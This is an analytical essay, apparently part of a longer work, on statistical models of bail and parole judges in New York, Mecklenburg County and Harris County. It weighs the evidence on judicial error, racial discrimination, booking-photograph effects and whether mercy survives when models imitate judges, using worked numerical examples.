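The model of the judges reproduces the habits they share, good or bad. Its predicted probabilities of detention vary little among low-risk defendants, which suggests that judges treated them consistently. The probabilities vary widely among high-risk defendants, so judges tended to jail some of them and treat others as if they were low-risk. Unrecorded facts can't explain this variation, because the model uses only recorded ones. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that judges gave too little weight to prior criminal record. The model reproduces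 this error, which helps explain why it does worse than the risk model. It may also reproduce any bias the judges share. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2020) attributes two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in the city to the disparate impact of release decisions.

### The carer who misses court

Compassion could produce the same result even if judges assessed risk perfectly. In an invented example, a court has room to jail 50 of 100 defendants. Fifty have long records and a 40% chance of missing court, and the other 50 have short records and a 20% chance. The judge knows these risks exactly. Ten of the people with long records care for someone at home, so she releases them and jails ten people with short records who live alone. On average, four of the ten carers and eight of the 40 others she releases miss court, for a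 total of 12.

The data don't record who is a carer. A model trained to predict the judge's decisions gives everyone with a long record an 80% probability of detention and everyone with a short record 20%. If the court jails the 50 people with the highest probabilities, it jails everyone with a long record, including all ten carers. Ten of the people it releases miss court, a sixth fewer than when the judge decides. By the reasoning of Kleinberg and colleagues, the judge misused unrecorded facts, but by her own standards she used them well, for a purpose that missed court dates don't measure.

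Compassion probably does not explain the whole New York result. Pity could lead a judge to release risky people, but it hardly explains why the stricter judges jailed many low-risk ones. If the second fifth of judges had jailed by risk, all of their extra detainees would have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The invented judge jailed low-risk people because the court had a fixed number of places and she wanted to spare the carers. A real New York judge who pitied a carer could release him and leave the place empty. Misjudged risk, or an inability to pay bail, is a more plausible explanation for the low-risk detainees than mercy.

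Compassion might still explain a good share of the risky releases. Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether considerations their model left out could explain the judges' choices. Releasing people by their risk of missing court would also have reduced re-arrests by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15.0%, which counts against the idea that judges accepted more missed court dates in order to keep violent people off the streets. Crowded jails did not explain the choices either, since the risk model did about as well when the researchers held its release rate to the city's actual rate in each three-month period. But they ran these checks on the risk model, and most of the checks concern public safety or the running of the jails rather than mercy.

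Kleinberg and colleagues had no data on defendants' jobs and families. New York's bail law lets judges consider these only as clues to risk, but they accept that some judges may also weigh them for other reasons. If so, the law gives those judges a reason not to disclose it, much as California's test of dangerousness does for parole commissioners.

### The Philadelphia experiment

To fill this gap, Kleinberg and colleagues turn to an experiment that John Goldkamp and Michael Gottfredson ran in Philadelphia in 1981. It enrolled 16 judges, who handled 1,920 cases. A random half of the judges received bail guidelines based on statistical predictions of which defendants would fail, for example by being re-arrested. These judges followed the guidelines much more often than the other judges' decisions happened to match them. They released more of the defendants charged with the least serious offences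 and fewer of those at highest risk.

Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that the judges had not been making the best decisions by their own standards, because they changed their decisions when they were given a risk score. If the judges had already been weighing everything they cared about correctly, including hardships that a risk score ignores, the score would have given them no useful information and they would have decided as before.

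That is a fair argument against the idea that judges knew the risks and accepted them, but it doesn't show that they cared only about risk. A judge might think a father has a 20% chance of missing court and release him because his daughter needs him. If the guidelines persuade her that the chance is 50%, she may decide that the daughter's need no longer outweighs the risk, even though she cares about the daughter as much as before. Judges who mix compassion with poor forecasts would therefore respond to the guidelines in much the same way as judges who have poor forecasts and no compassion.

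The guidelines may also have changed decisions without changing anyone's opinion of the risk. A judge who worries that she will be blamed if a defendant reoffends is better protected if she followed an official recommendation. Some judges may have complied for that reason, and a few may have decided against merciful releases that they still thought were right.

The most useful cases for studying compassion would be those in which judges had the guidelines and departed from them. If the departures mostly favoured people with dependants, that would suggest that judges still showed mercy when they had better information. Kleinberg and colleagues rely on the overall rate of agreement, which cannot show whether this happened. A better experiment would give every judge the same risk score and vary whether the file mentions a sick child.

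The Philadelphia data are also weak evidence of what New York judges valued, because they come from another city more than 25 years earlier and cover only eight judges with guidelines and eight without. Kleinberg and colleagues are fairly careful on this point, writing that the data suggest the missing information on jobs and family is unlikely to explain their findings by itself. They call for more detailed experiments with decision aids.

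### How many judges misjudge risk

Ashesh Rambachan later studied how to show that a judge has made a mistake when researchers can observe neither her values nor everything she knew. His *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024) sets out conditions under which this is possible and derives a statistical test. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that at least 20% of judges in New York make "systematic prediction mistakes about misconduct risk given defendant characteristics".

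The difficulty is that some set of values can justify almost any decision. A judge who releases a very risky man may simply think that jail is worse than a missed court date. To rule this out, the researcher has to assume that certain recorded facts matter to the judge only as clues to risk. Suppose age is such a fact. The judge should then apply the same limit to everyone, whatever their age, and release people whose risk she puts below it. If she estimates risk correctly, no age group among the people she releases can be riskier on average than the limit, and no age group among the people she jails can be safer. For any two ages *a* and *b*, therefore,

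$$P(\text{miss court}\mid \text{released}, a) \;\le\; P(\text{miss court}\mid \text{jailed}, b)$$

If half of the 40-year-olds a judge releases miss court, while at most 30% of the 20-year-olds she jails would have done so, no single risk limit fits her decisions, so she must have misjudged somebody's risk. This holds even if she had private information, because the average risk would still have to be below the limit for the people she released and above it for those she jailed.

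The right-hand side of the inequality concerns people in jail, whose outcomes are missing. Because cases are assigned almost at random, other judges' decisions help here too. If another judge with a similar caseload released most of her 20-year-olds, their behaviour limits how risky the 20-year-olds jailed by the first judge could have been. These limits are often loose, so the test catches only clear violations. The estimate is therefore "at least" 20%, and a judge who passes may still be making mistakes that can't be detected from the data.

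This is a firmer basis for claiming error than a comparison of average missed court dates, because it allows judges to value liberty as highly as they like. It is also plausible that some judges misread risk. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, call the forecast "intrinsically challenging" even for experienced judges, because people find it hard to think in probabilities.

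Compassion can still look like error if the assumption about values is wrong. Perhaps the judge in the example released the 40-year-olds because many of them had children at home, and she would accept a 50% risk for a child's sake but not a 30% risk from a single man of 20. Her decisions would then violate the inequality even though she knew every risk exactly. The researcher could allow for this by letting the limit vary with age, but each fact he treats as possibly relevant to her values leaves him fewer comparisons for catching mistakes. He also can't let the limit vary with family circumstances, which mattered to her, because they aren't in the data. Her reasons would show whether she was compassionate or mistaken. Some magistrates in Harris County wrote theirs down, so Manchanda and colleagues could read the reasons for otherwise unexplained decisions.

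## Faces and race in bail decisions

The New York data left out everything a judge sees in the courtroom, so Kleinberg and colleagues could only infer that something there had led judges to make mistakes. The defendant's face is easier to recover than most unrecorded facts, because jails photograph the people they book. For *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) collected these photographs for Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, which includes Charlotte, and tested how well a defendant's face predicts whether a judge will jail them.

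They had 51,751 usable arrests from 2017 to early 2020, and judges detained about 23% of the defendants. One model learned the judges' decisions from the charge, criminal record, age and sex. Another learned them from nothing but the pixels of the photograph. The researchers then combined the two and scored the results by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen jailed defendant above a randomly chosen released one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The combined model scored 0.780 and the photograph alone 0.625, so the photograph's share of the improvement over guessing was

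$$\frac{0.625-0.5}{0.780-0.5} = 44.6\%$$

On another common measure, the share of the variation in decisions that a model explains, the photograph accounted for 0.03 of the 0.11 explained, or about 27%. This is why the face is said to explain between a quarter and nearly half of the *predictable* variation. Most of the variation was not predictable, and the face explained only about 3% of the total.

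Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest photograph scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. The corresponding gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes was 4.8 points. This comparison somewhat favors the photograph, because it sets a score built to predict detention against a single fact from the file.

The defendant's sex alone accounted for about 20% of the variation in the photograph model's predictions. Adding age, race, skin tone, ratings of traits such as attractiveness and trustworthiness, and people's guesses about whom the judge had jailed raised this to only 22%. The model's score predicted judges' decisions almost as well after the researchers controlled for all these factors.

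### Putting names to the differences

Nobody can tell which facial features a network uses by inspecting its millions of parameters, and any two real faces differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate those features. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore trained another program to generate realistic booking photographs. They started with an artificial face and altered it step by step in the direction that most raised or lowered the predicted chance of detention, while keeping it realistic. Two versions of one man's face had predicted chances of 13% and 41%. To check the method, they had first altered faces by predicted age, and viewers picked the older version 97.8% of the time.

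The researchers then showed 54 online workers pairs of faces, paid them for guessing which face had the higher predicted chance of detention, and told them the answer each time. The workers' accuracy started close to 50% and reached 67% after 30 pairs. When asked what differed between the faces, nearly 40% of the workers mentioned grooming. The researchers had outsiders name the difference because they feared reading their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with inkblots.

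To find a second feature, they retrained the model on pairs of jailed and released defendants with similar grooming and skin tone. This time about 22% of the comments described a wider, fuller or heavier face.

Separate workers rated the real photographs for both features, and the researchers compared these ratings with the judges' decisions. Judges jailed the best-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed quarter, and the heaviest-faced quarter 7 points less often than the thinnest-faced. The main findings held up on arrests that the researchers did not analyze until the journal had accepted the article.

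The evidence is stronger for the heavy face than for grooming. When the researchers controlled for demographics, other facial traits and human guesses, the relationship between a heavy face and detention barely changed, whereas the one for grooming roughly halved and was significant only at the 10% level. Together the two features explain less than 1% of the variation in judges' decisions. Even with all the familiar features added, they explain only 27% of the variation in the photograph model's predictions, so most of what the model detects in faces has not been identified.

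A correlation with detention doesn't prove that judges reacted to these features. In a further experiment, online workers acted as judges and saw randomly altered faces with randomly assigned criminal records. They were more inclined to jail defendants who looked less groomed or had thinner faces. These effects were as large as moving a defendant up 4 and 6 percentile points, respectively, in predicted rearrest risk. This supports a causal effect on people in general, though the workers were not judges and their decisions were hypothetical.

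Ability to pay bail is another possible explanation. In these data, a defendant with cash bail counts as released only if he posts it within three days, so a tidy appearance might predict release partly because tidy defendants are more able to raise the money. The researchers had raters judge each defendant's social and economic position from the photograph, and both features still predicted detention after they controlled for these ratings. But a stranger's impression of a photograph is only a rough measure of whether a defendant or his family can raise bail in time.

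### A clue to risk, or to sympathy

Judges in North Carolina may consider the risk that a defendant will flee or be rearrested, so it might make sense for them to use a defendant's face if it revealed that risk. The face did reveal some of that risk, because police more often rearrested released defendants with higher photograph scores. Ludwig and Mullainathan then calculated whether the relationship between scores and rearrest was strong enough to justify the judges' reaction.

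Detention rises by 0.61 for each unit of predicted rearrest risk and by 0.70 for each unit of the photograph score. If judges cared about faces only as clues to rearrest, each unit of the score should correspond to about 1.14 units of risk (0.70/0.61). Among released defendants, it corresponded to 0.61 units, just over half that. The figure for jailed defendants is unknown, but it would have to be nearly five times the figure for released defendants to make up the difference, which the researchers consider implausible. They tentatively conclude that judges were making mistakes.

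The conclusion is rightly tentative. The calculation assumes that judges react as strongly to a risk they read in a face as to one they read in a file, but the New York study gives reason to think they underweight the file. The calculation also leaves out missed court dates. It uses the photograph score as a whole, so it can't show whether grooming or a heavy face predicts rearrest by itself.

Even if judges were more lenient toward tidy and heavy-faced defendants for reasons unrelated to risk, it would be hard to call this compassion, because a tidy appearance is not a hardship. If anything, dishevelled defendants are more likely to have slept on the street or to be ill, and judges jailed them more often. This leniency is closer to the liking for charming defendants that Wistrich and colleagues studied.

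Some compassion may be present in the large part of the photograph score that remains unexplained. Judges might, for example, be more lenient when a defendant looks frail. A model with access to photographs could learn that, but it would also learn the judges' preference for tidy people. The New York predicted judge had no photographs, so most of the influence of faces was left in its residual. Richer data give a model more chances to detect hardship, but they also make the judges' tastes part of the prediction instead of leaving them as unexplained variation.

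### Measuring discrimination without knowing the risks

Race is also visible in a face, but the photograph study provides little evidence about how judges treat it. Among defendants of the same sex and age, the model's predictions for Black and white people differed by 0.3 points, while those for the lightest and darkest skin differed by 4.4. The size of a gap does not show whether judges discriminated, because the groups may have differed in risk. A small gap could be unfair to a less risky group that deserved a larger advantage, and a large gap could reflect a real difference in risk.

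Arnold and colleagues found a way around this for New York City. They define discrimination as a difference in release rates between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way if released. Behavior here means whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again. Nobody can observe how every defendant would behave, but they show that knowing each group's average risk is enough to measure discrimination.

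In an invented example, a judge sees 100 white and 100 Black defendants. She releases 80 of the white defendants, 12 of whom misbehave, and 71 of the Black defendants, 15 of whom misbehave. The raw gap is nine points. Now suppose that 20 of the white defendants and 30 of the Black ones would have misbehaved if she had released everyone. Her decisions can then be split as follows:

| How defendants would behave | White defendants released | Black defendants released | Gap |
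|---|---|---|---|
| Well | 68 of 80 (85%) | 56 of 70 (80%) | 5 points |
| Badly | 12 of 20 (60%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 10 points |

Of the 200 defendants, 75% would behave well and 25% badly. Weighting the two gaps by these shares gives 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.25 points of discrimination. The remaining 2.75 points of the raw gap come from the difference in risk.

The 20 and the 30 are hard to find. The near-random assignment of judges helps here too, because if a judge released everybody, the misconduct rates among those defendants would show the average risk of each group. No judge is that lenient, so Arnold and colleagues look at how misconduct among released defendants changes with the release rates of the most lenient judges, and extend the pattern to a release rate of 100%, separately for white and Black defendants.

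The raw gap in New York was 6.8 points. By the paper's most conservative estimate, discrimination accounts for 4.2 of these points, or 62%, which the paper rounds to two-thirds. At least 87% of judges made decisions with some racial disparity of this kind, and the disparity was larger among stricter judges. The result depends on correctly extending the pattern beyond the observed judges, though it was similar under several methods of doing so.

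Arnold and colleagues use "discrimination" broadly, to include indirect discrimination through facts that look neutral. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a judge who gives everyone's arrests the same weight will still jail Black defendants more often than white defendants of equal risk. The 62% therefore reflects more than prejudice. Using a further model of the judges' behaviour, however, the researchers found evidence both of racial bias and of judges using race as a clue to risk.

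The measure also treats risk as the only legitimate reason for a decision. It would rightly find bias if a judge felt sorry for white fathers and not for Black ones, but it would also find bias if a judge showed equal mercy to everyone with a particular hardship and that hardship was more common in one group.

### What averaging keeps

The proposal to average out disagreement between judges works for errors that point in different directions. In another invented example, each judge scores a defendant's suitability for release out of 100. A white and a Black defendant both deserve 60, but every judge takes ten points off Black defendants without noticing it. Each judge also makes a random error, independent of the others' and typically about 20 points in size. With *r* equal to 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, the average score from *n* judges is

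$$\bar{s} = 60 - 10r + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} e_j$$

The last term covers passing influences on a judge. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) cites a finding that Louisiana judges gave sentences about 6% longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. Averaging over 100 judges reduces the typical random error from 20 points to two but leaves the ten-point deduction unchanged.

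Averaging judges' scores can make the outcome worse for Black defendants. Suppose the court releases anyone who scores above 55, and the errors follow a bell curve. A single judge would release about 60% of such white defendants and 40% of such Black defendants. The average of 100 judges would release more than 99% of the white defendants and fewer than 1% of the Black ones, because the single judge would release Black defendants only when random error pushed their scores above 55, and averaging removes most of that error. The result depends on the cut-off, however. At 40, the average would release nearly everyone of either race, and the gap in releases would disappear even though the gap in scores remained.

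Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, point out that past criminal justice data carry the biases of the institutions that produced them. The statistician Kristian Lum warned in 2017 of the danger of learning from such data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that seemingly innocent facts can stand in for race, such as postcode and also age, because Black defendants in the US tend to be younger than white ones. Deleting the race column before training a model may therefore not remove the bias.

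To see how this works, take 100 white and 100 Black defendants who all pose the same risk. Judges release 70% of the white defendants and 50% of the Black ones. They pay no attention to where anyone lives, but 80 of the Black defendants and 20 of the white ones live in the east of the city, and the rest live in the west. A model that knows only the district learns these release rates:

- **East:** 40 Black and 14 white defendants released, or 54 of 100.
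- **West:** 10 Black and 56 white defendants released, or 66 of 100.

The model therefore gives Black defendants an average probability of release of 56.4% and white defendants 63.6%. Deleting race cut the gap from 20 points to 7.2, which is an improvement, but it also lowered the chances of white people in the east, whom the judges had treated well. If one district were 95% Black and the other 95% white, 16.2 points of the gap would remain. Adding a photograph would restore nearly all of the original gap, since Ludwig and Mullainathan could predict race from booking photographs almost perfectly.

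Such a model would pass a test that changes only the defendant's recorded race, because race is not one of its inputs. Finding the remaining gap requires data on race, since equally risky people of different races must be compared. Correcting the gap requires that data too. Arnold and colleagues used their estimates to simulate release targets for each race, and found that applying these targets to every judge could nearly eliminate the disparity.

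The amount of racial bias will differ between datasets. Ludwig and Mullainathan note in their 2021 article that parole may be one of the few parts of the American justice system where studies do not consistently find substantial racial discrimination. A model trained on the decisions of California's parole commissioners might therefore learn less bias than one trained on those of New York's bail judges.

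### The power to be lenient

In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), Warren McCleskey, a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia, challenged his sentence with statistics showing large racial disparities in the state's use of the death penalty. The US Supreme Court rejected his challenge. According to Arnold and colleagues, it held that the statistics could not support an inference that anyone who decided his case had acted with a discriminatory purpose.

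The Court accepted that a power to be lenient is also a power to discriminate. It still kept the discretion because it believed a death penalty with no room for individual mercy would be alien to American ideas of criminal justice. A juror who can spare a man because of his terrible childhood can also spare him because he is white, and nobody can enforce a ban on racial leniency without some way of knowing the juror's reason.

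Taking away judges' discretion would at least end both kinds of leniency. Handing decisions to a model of the average judge would preserve a preference for white defendants that most judges share, but lose one judge's mercy towards a man whose hardship is missing from the file. The New York evidence does not suggest that making judges stricter would help either, since the stricter judges there showed larger racial disparities.

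## Harris County bail: the decisions that simple models could not explain

Jurors don't have to explain why they spare a defendant, and bail magistrates in Harris County mainly have to explain their harsh decisions. The rules of the Harris County Criminal Courts at Law give magistrates "complete discretion" to release anyone accused of a misdemeanor on a personal bond. A magistrate who requires bail money must put her findings on the record. If the defendant can't afford the sum, she must find clear and convincing evidence that no milder condition would reasonably protect the public or prevent flight.

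These rules came out of a lawsuit. The county used to set misdemeanor bail from a price list that started at $500 and rose in steps of $500 with the charge and the criminal record. Hearings lasted a minute or two, and magistrates nearly always followed the list, so a model trained on their decisions would have learned little beyond it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, noted in 2018 that the written rules already allowed individual assessment, but that the trial court had found that magistrates followed an unwritten custom instead.

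The county settled in 2019. Under the consent decree entered by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2019), most people arrested for misdemeanors go home without a hearing. According to KSAT's *Harris County’s cashless bail policy for misdemeanors upheld* (2026), about 28,000 people a year are released this way, and on 5 October 2026 a federal judge refused to end the settlement. Hearings are now reserved for more serious cases, such as domestic violence, repeat drunk driving and arrests of people already on bail.

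Harris County's rules leave more room for compassion than New York's bail law does. Defendants can speak about anything relevant to their release, and staff ask them how much they could pay without hardship to themselves or their dependants. The rule on personal bonds doesn't require the magistrate's reason to be about risk, so she could release a father for his child's sake. But she wouldn't have to write that reason down, so compassion may be the least documented reason in the files.

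Manchanda and colleagues started with 531,921 cases from 2020 to early 2025. They kept only the first hearing in each case with a known hearing outcome, which left 64,803 cases. They then dropped more than half of those because staff had recommended release and the magistrate had agreed on paper without a full hearing. In the final 22,361 cases, 17.5% of defendants got a personal bond after a contested hearing. That rate understates how lenient the county's magistrates are overall because it leaves out the releases approved on paper.

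### Listing every good simple model

The researchers wanted to know whether a short list of questions could reproduce each magistrate's decisions. They used decision trees, which predict a decision from the answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is 24 or younger. Many trees can fit the same decisions about equally well, and one tree may get a case right that another gets wrong. The researchers therefore listed all the trees that fit each magistrate's decisions well. Statisticians call such a list a Rashomon set.

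The program they used, TreeFARMS, gives each tree *t* a score, and lower is better:

$$\text{score}(t) = \text{error}(t) + 0.005 \times \text{leaves}(t)$$

A tree's leaves are the points where it makes a prediction. An extra leaf was worth adding only if it reduced the error by at least half a percentage point. The error gave grants and refusals equal weight overall, although grants were much rarer. No tree could have more than five questions in a row, and the researchers kept every tree whose score was within 1% of the best. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees (2022)*, which introduced TreeFARMS, compares it with four other approaches and finds that only TreeFARMS is guaranteed to find the whole set of near-best trees.

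Manchanda and colleagues call a case "unexplainable" if every decision tree on the magistrate's list mispredicts the magistrate's decision. The share of unexplainable cases ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates and was about 18% overall, or roughly 4,000 cases.

These percentages depend partly on the tolerance setting. A looser tolerance would add trees to the list, and each new tree might predict a case that the others had missed, so the number of unexplainable cases could only fall or stay the same. One magistrate's list had seven trees and another's had 1,188. A magistrate with a short list may have more unexplainable cases simply because there were fewer trees to predict them. TreeFARMS needs the tolerance in advance, but *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees (2025)* presents a newer method that finds trees in order of quality, so a researcher can stop at a chosen number instead.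 That would have helped here by allowing lists of equal length.

### A hundred cases read by hand

The researchers read the records of 100 cases that the simple models could not explain and found an explanation for each. In some, the form contained an error, such as two types of bond ticked. In others, the magistrate knew something from outside the county, such as that the defendant had a charge pending elsewhere or had missed court while in custody there. In the rest, the explanation was a detail of the case that the database left out, usually because it came up at the hearing.

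Two assault cases show how much such details can matter. Both defendants faced the same class of misdemeanor charge for assaulting a family member, and their cases looked similar in the database. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and the magistrate gave him a personal bond. The other had punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child, and did not get a personal bond.

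Manchanda and colleagues conclude that all 100 cases were unexplainable "due to noise", and they remove every unexplainable case from the rest of their analysis. They use "noise" to mean anything the recorded facts can't account for. None of the three explanations is noise in Kahneman and colleagues' sense. A form error is a mistake in the record, not a judgment. The other two are reasons for treating people differently, and few would say the two assaults deserved the same decision.

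Removing these cases makes sense for the researchers' purpose, which was to find out which recorded facts magistrates rely on. Decisions based on unrecorded facts would make that harder to determine. But it also removes the best examples for teaching a model compassion. A sick child at home is the sort of fact that comes up at a hearing and is never entered in the database. If a magistrate releases the child's father when she would normally refuse release, all the trees will probably predict a refusal, and the case will drop out before the final model is trained.

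None of the examples in the paper shows a magistrate acting out of pity. The case of the man in custody elsewhere concerned risk, and the assault cases concerned danger. The paper does not give the number of cases in each category or the number that involved hardship. Reading the forms would also miss some merciful releases, because magistrates do not have to explain a personal bond. So the 100 cases are good evidence that magistrates act on facts missing from the data, but they do not show how often those facts aroused pity.

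Even the evidence about missing facts needs a comparison with cases that the trees predicted correctly. Almost any bail file contains some detail that a database lacks, and a reader looking for an explanation will tend to find one. If the missing details caused the surprising decisions, they should be less common or less striking in the correctly predicted cases, but the researchers report no such check. It is also a little suspicious that none of the 100 decisions was attributed to a bad mood or a dislike of the defendant, reasons that a magistrate would be unlikely to write on the form.

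The study has no data on what defendants did after release, so it can't show whether the magistrates used their extra information well. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that unrecorded facts mostly misled New York's judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a similar conclusion about most judges who overruled an algorithm. *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a digest of their study by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, lists details of the current charges and the defendant's mental health among the facts that those judges could see and the algorithm did not use. But both studies evaluate judges by defendants' misconduct after release, which does not measure mercy.

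### How accurate the trees are

After removing some cases, the researchers fitted a new tree to each magistrate's remaining cases. The tree matched at least 85% of the decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates, and they concluded that magistrates "generally behave algorithmically".

Before the removal, the best tree reached 85% for only four of the 21. The later trees could be somewhat more complicated, which accounts for part of the improvement. But accuracy has to rise when researchers delete the cases that their models get wrong. If a tree is right in a share *a* of cases and they remove a share *u* in which it is wrong, its accuracy becomes

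$$a' = \frac{a}{1-u}$$

Before the removal, the best trees averaged 78% accuracy across the magistrates. Deleting 18% of the cases, all ones the trees got wrong, would raise that to about 95% even if the trees predicted the remaining cases no better. For one magistrate, accuracy rose from 66% to 92%, and deleting 28% of the cases, again all errors by the tree, would be enough to produce that rise.

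If a magistrate tossed a coin for every defendant, and only one tree made the list, that tree would be right about half the time. Once the decisions it got wrong were removed, it would correctly predict every one that remained. The 85% figure therefore can't rule out coin tossing, though the magistrates surely weren't doing that. The earlier figures are better evidence, and they suggest that simple rules describe some magistrates very well and others rather poorly.

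Even an accuracy of 85% is only slightly better than that of a rule that always refuses a personal bond, since magistrates refused one in 82.5% of the cases. The researchers therefore also report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on grants and the accuracy on refusals. A rule that always refuses scores 50% on this measure because it gets every refusal right and every grant wrong. The tree that matched 92% of one magistrate's decisions had a balanced accuracy of 93%, so it also predicted that magistrate's grants well, at least among the cases that remained.

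Many of the releases such a tree predicts would still be wrong, because releases are rare. If the magistrate grants personal bonds in 175 of 1,000 cases, a tree that is right 90% of the time on both grants and refusals would correctly predict about 158 of the 175 releases. It would also predict release for about 83 of the 825 people she refused, so about a third of its predicted releases would be wrong.

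The researchers also measured which recorded facts matter most to each magistrate. Age was important for all 21, and whether the defendant was Black was among the top 15 facts for 12 of them. Williams and Kolter (2021), in *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions*, found something similar in Pennsylvania, where nearly all of the 50 busiest magistrates were more willing to require cash bail from Black defendants than from white defendants with the same estimated chance of missing court. So the predictable part of a magistrate's decisions, which the removal leaves in place, may contain bias.

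It may also contain some compassion. Homelessness counted for much more with one Harris County magistrate than with another, and one of the decision trees for a third used whether the defendant had a medical condition. Both are hardships recorded in the data. But the importance scores show only how much worse the predictions become without a fact. A magistrate might release homeless people because she feels for them, or refuse to because she thinks the court will never find them again, and homelessness would get a high score either way.

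### Release into someone else's custody

Some of the trees predicted personal bonds for defendants with an ICE hold, which means that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement has asked the jail to keep them for its agents. Someone who saw only the trees might think that the magistrates were being kind to these defendants because they felt sorry for people facing deportation.

Manchanda and colleagues proposed a different explanation based on the forms. When a higher authority has a hold on a defendant, the magistrate typically expects that authority to deal with him, so she often grants a personal bond. In 2018 the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas listed a federal immigration detainer as an example of a "formal hold". The bond does not mean that the defendant goes home. According to a note in the current rules of the Harris County Criminal Courts at Law, someone with another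 lawful hold is released to that hold and not from custody.

The database records a 1 for release both for this defendant and for a man who went home to his family. A model trained to imitate the magistrates would accurately learn that an ICE hold predicts release. It would even seem to pass part of a test for compassion, because adding an ICE hold to a file would push its output towards release, just as adding a sick child should. The prediction would be correct, but it would be wrong to interpret it as compassion. If a court then used the model in a county where immigration agents rarely collected anyone, it would free the kind of people whom the magistrates had expected to stay locked up.

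Magistrates also sometimes granted a personal bond to someone with a more serious felony charge pending, because they reasoned that the felony case would ensure punishment if he offended again. The researchers meant to exclude everyone with an existing hold, since magistrates seemed to treat holds as a safeguard. But immigration holds evidently stayed in the data, as they were among the most important facts for at least one magistrate. A simple improvement would be to record where each defendant went after the hearing, so that a model could distinguish a release from a transfer.

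### Agreement with oneself and with colleagues

No two magistrates decided the same case, so the researchers compared similar ones. They took a case from one magistrate, found a similar case that she had decided and another that a colleague had decided, and checked whether the outcomes matched. They judged similarity by giving extra weight to the offence, the defendant's age and a few other important facts, and repeated the comparison about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates. A magistrate's decision matched her own decision in a similar case about 76% of the time, and a colleague's about 55% of the time.

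The researchers compare these figures with 50%, which they treat as random guessing. That is probably too low. If one magistrate grants a share *p* of personal bonds and another a share *q*, and neither pays any attention to the facts, they agree with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

Two magistrates who each grant release in 17.5% of cases would agree 71% of the time by chance, because both usually refuse. Agreement of 76% is therefore only slightly better than chance, and 55% is well below it. Agreement below chance would be strange, so either the comparisons contained more releases than the data as a whole, or some magistrates with few cases were much more lenient than their busier colleagues. Without knowing which, it is hard to say how consistent the magistrates were.

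The gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure alone. The researchers matched cases only on recorded facts, so two "similar" defendants may differ in whether they have a sick child. Such differences lower both figures, because they also exist among cases decided by the same magistrate. If all the magistrates saw the same mix of defendants, unrecorded facts couldn't explain why they agreed with themselves more than with colleagues. The gap would then come from lasting differences between magistrates, which are level noise and stable pattern noise.

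The mix of cases did differ somewhat between magistrates. A model that predicted the magistrate from the facts of the case had a balanced accuracy of 12.7%, compared with 4.8% for random guessing. ICE holds, poverty and certain offences were more common before some magistrates than others. The researchers note that age and the number of earlier warrants, which matter most to the decisions, seemed to be spread more evenly. Some of the gap between magistrates may still come from differences between defendants, including unrecorded ones.

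The paper's most striking figure is that predictions for two of the magistrates differ in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or younger. The researchers let each magistrate's trees vote on the same cases and counted how often the two votes differed. The figure therefore doesn't establish that one magistrate shows mercy to the young and the other does not. The researchers also searched every pair of magistrates for the conditions that best predicted disagreement, so the examples they print are bound to be extreme.

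The trees' predictions for these two magistrates differed in about 56% of all the cases compared, across all ages. Two real magistrates who each granted personal bonds in 17.5% of cases would disagree in at most 35% of the same cases, even if they never released the same person. The trees probably differ more because the researchers trained them to give grants and refusals equal weight, which makes them predict release much more often than magistrates grant it. The two magistrates may well treat young people differently, but the real difference is likely to be smaller than the 94% figure suggests, and the paper does not say which of them is more lenient or why.

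## The hungry-judge study, and leniency during Ramadan and on birthdays

Individual magistrates in Harris County sometimes decided similar cases differently, and some of this inconsistency may have been occasion noise, or variation within one judge. The most famous evidence of occasion noise comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) reported that judges granted most requests at the start of a session and almost none just before they stopped to eat.

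### Parole hearings between meals

The researchers collected 1,112 rulings that eight judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges led two boards that handled about 40% of Israel's parole requests, and a criminologist and a social worker advised them. About 78% of the prisoners asked for parole, and the rest asked for a change in their conditions, such as the removal of a tracking device. A judge typically decided 23 cases a day, at six minutes each. Breaks for a late-morning snack and for lunch divided the day into three sessions.

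Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the break.

The fall to zero overstates what happened in most sessions. Sessions ranged from two to 28 cases, so the figures for the latest positions are based on few rulings. Danziger and colleagues report in their supplement that the fall is about 45 points if one counts only 80% of the cases in each session. Nearly half of the "rejections" were postponements, which the board usually reviewed about a month later. The researchers counted them as rejections because the prisoner stayed in prison either way.

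The decline remained when they controlled for the crime, the time served, earlier imprisonments and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme to go to. In one of their models, each further case in a session multiplied the odds of a favourable ruling by about 0.8. Starting from a 65% chance, the odds ten cases later would be

$$\frac{0.65}{0.35}\times e^{-0.217\times 10}\approx 0.21$$

which is a chance of about 17%.

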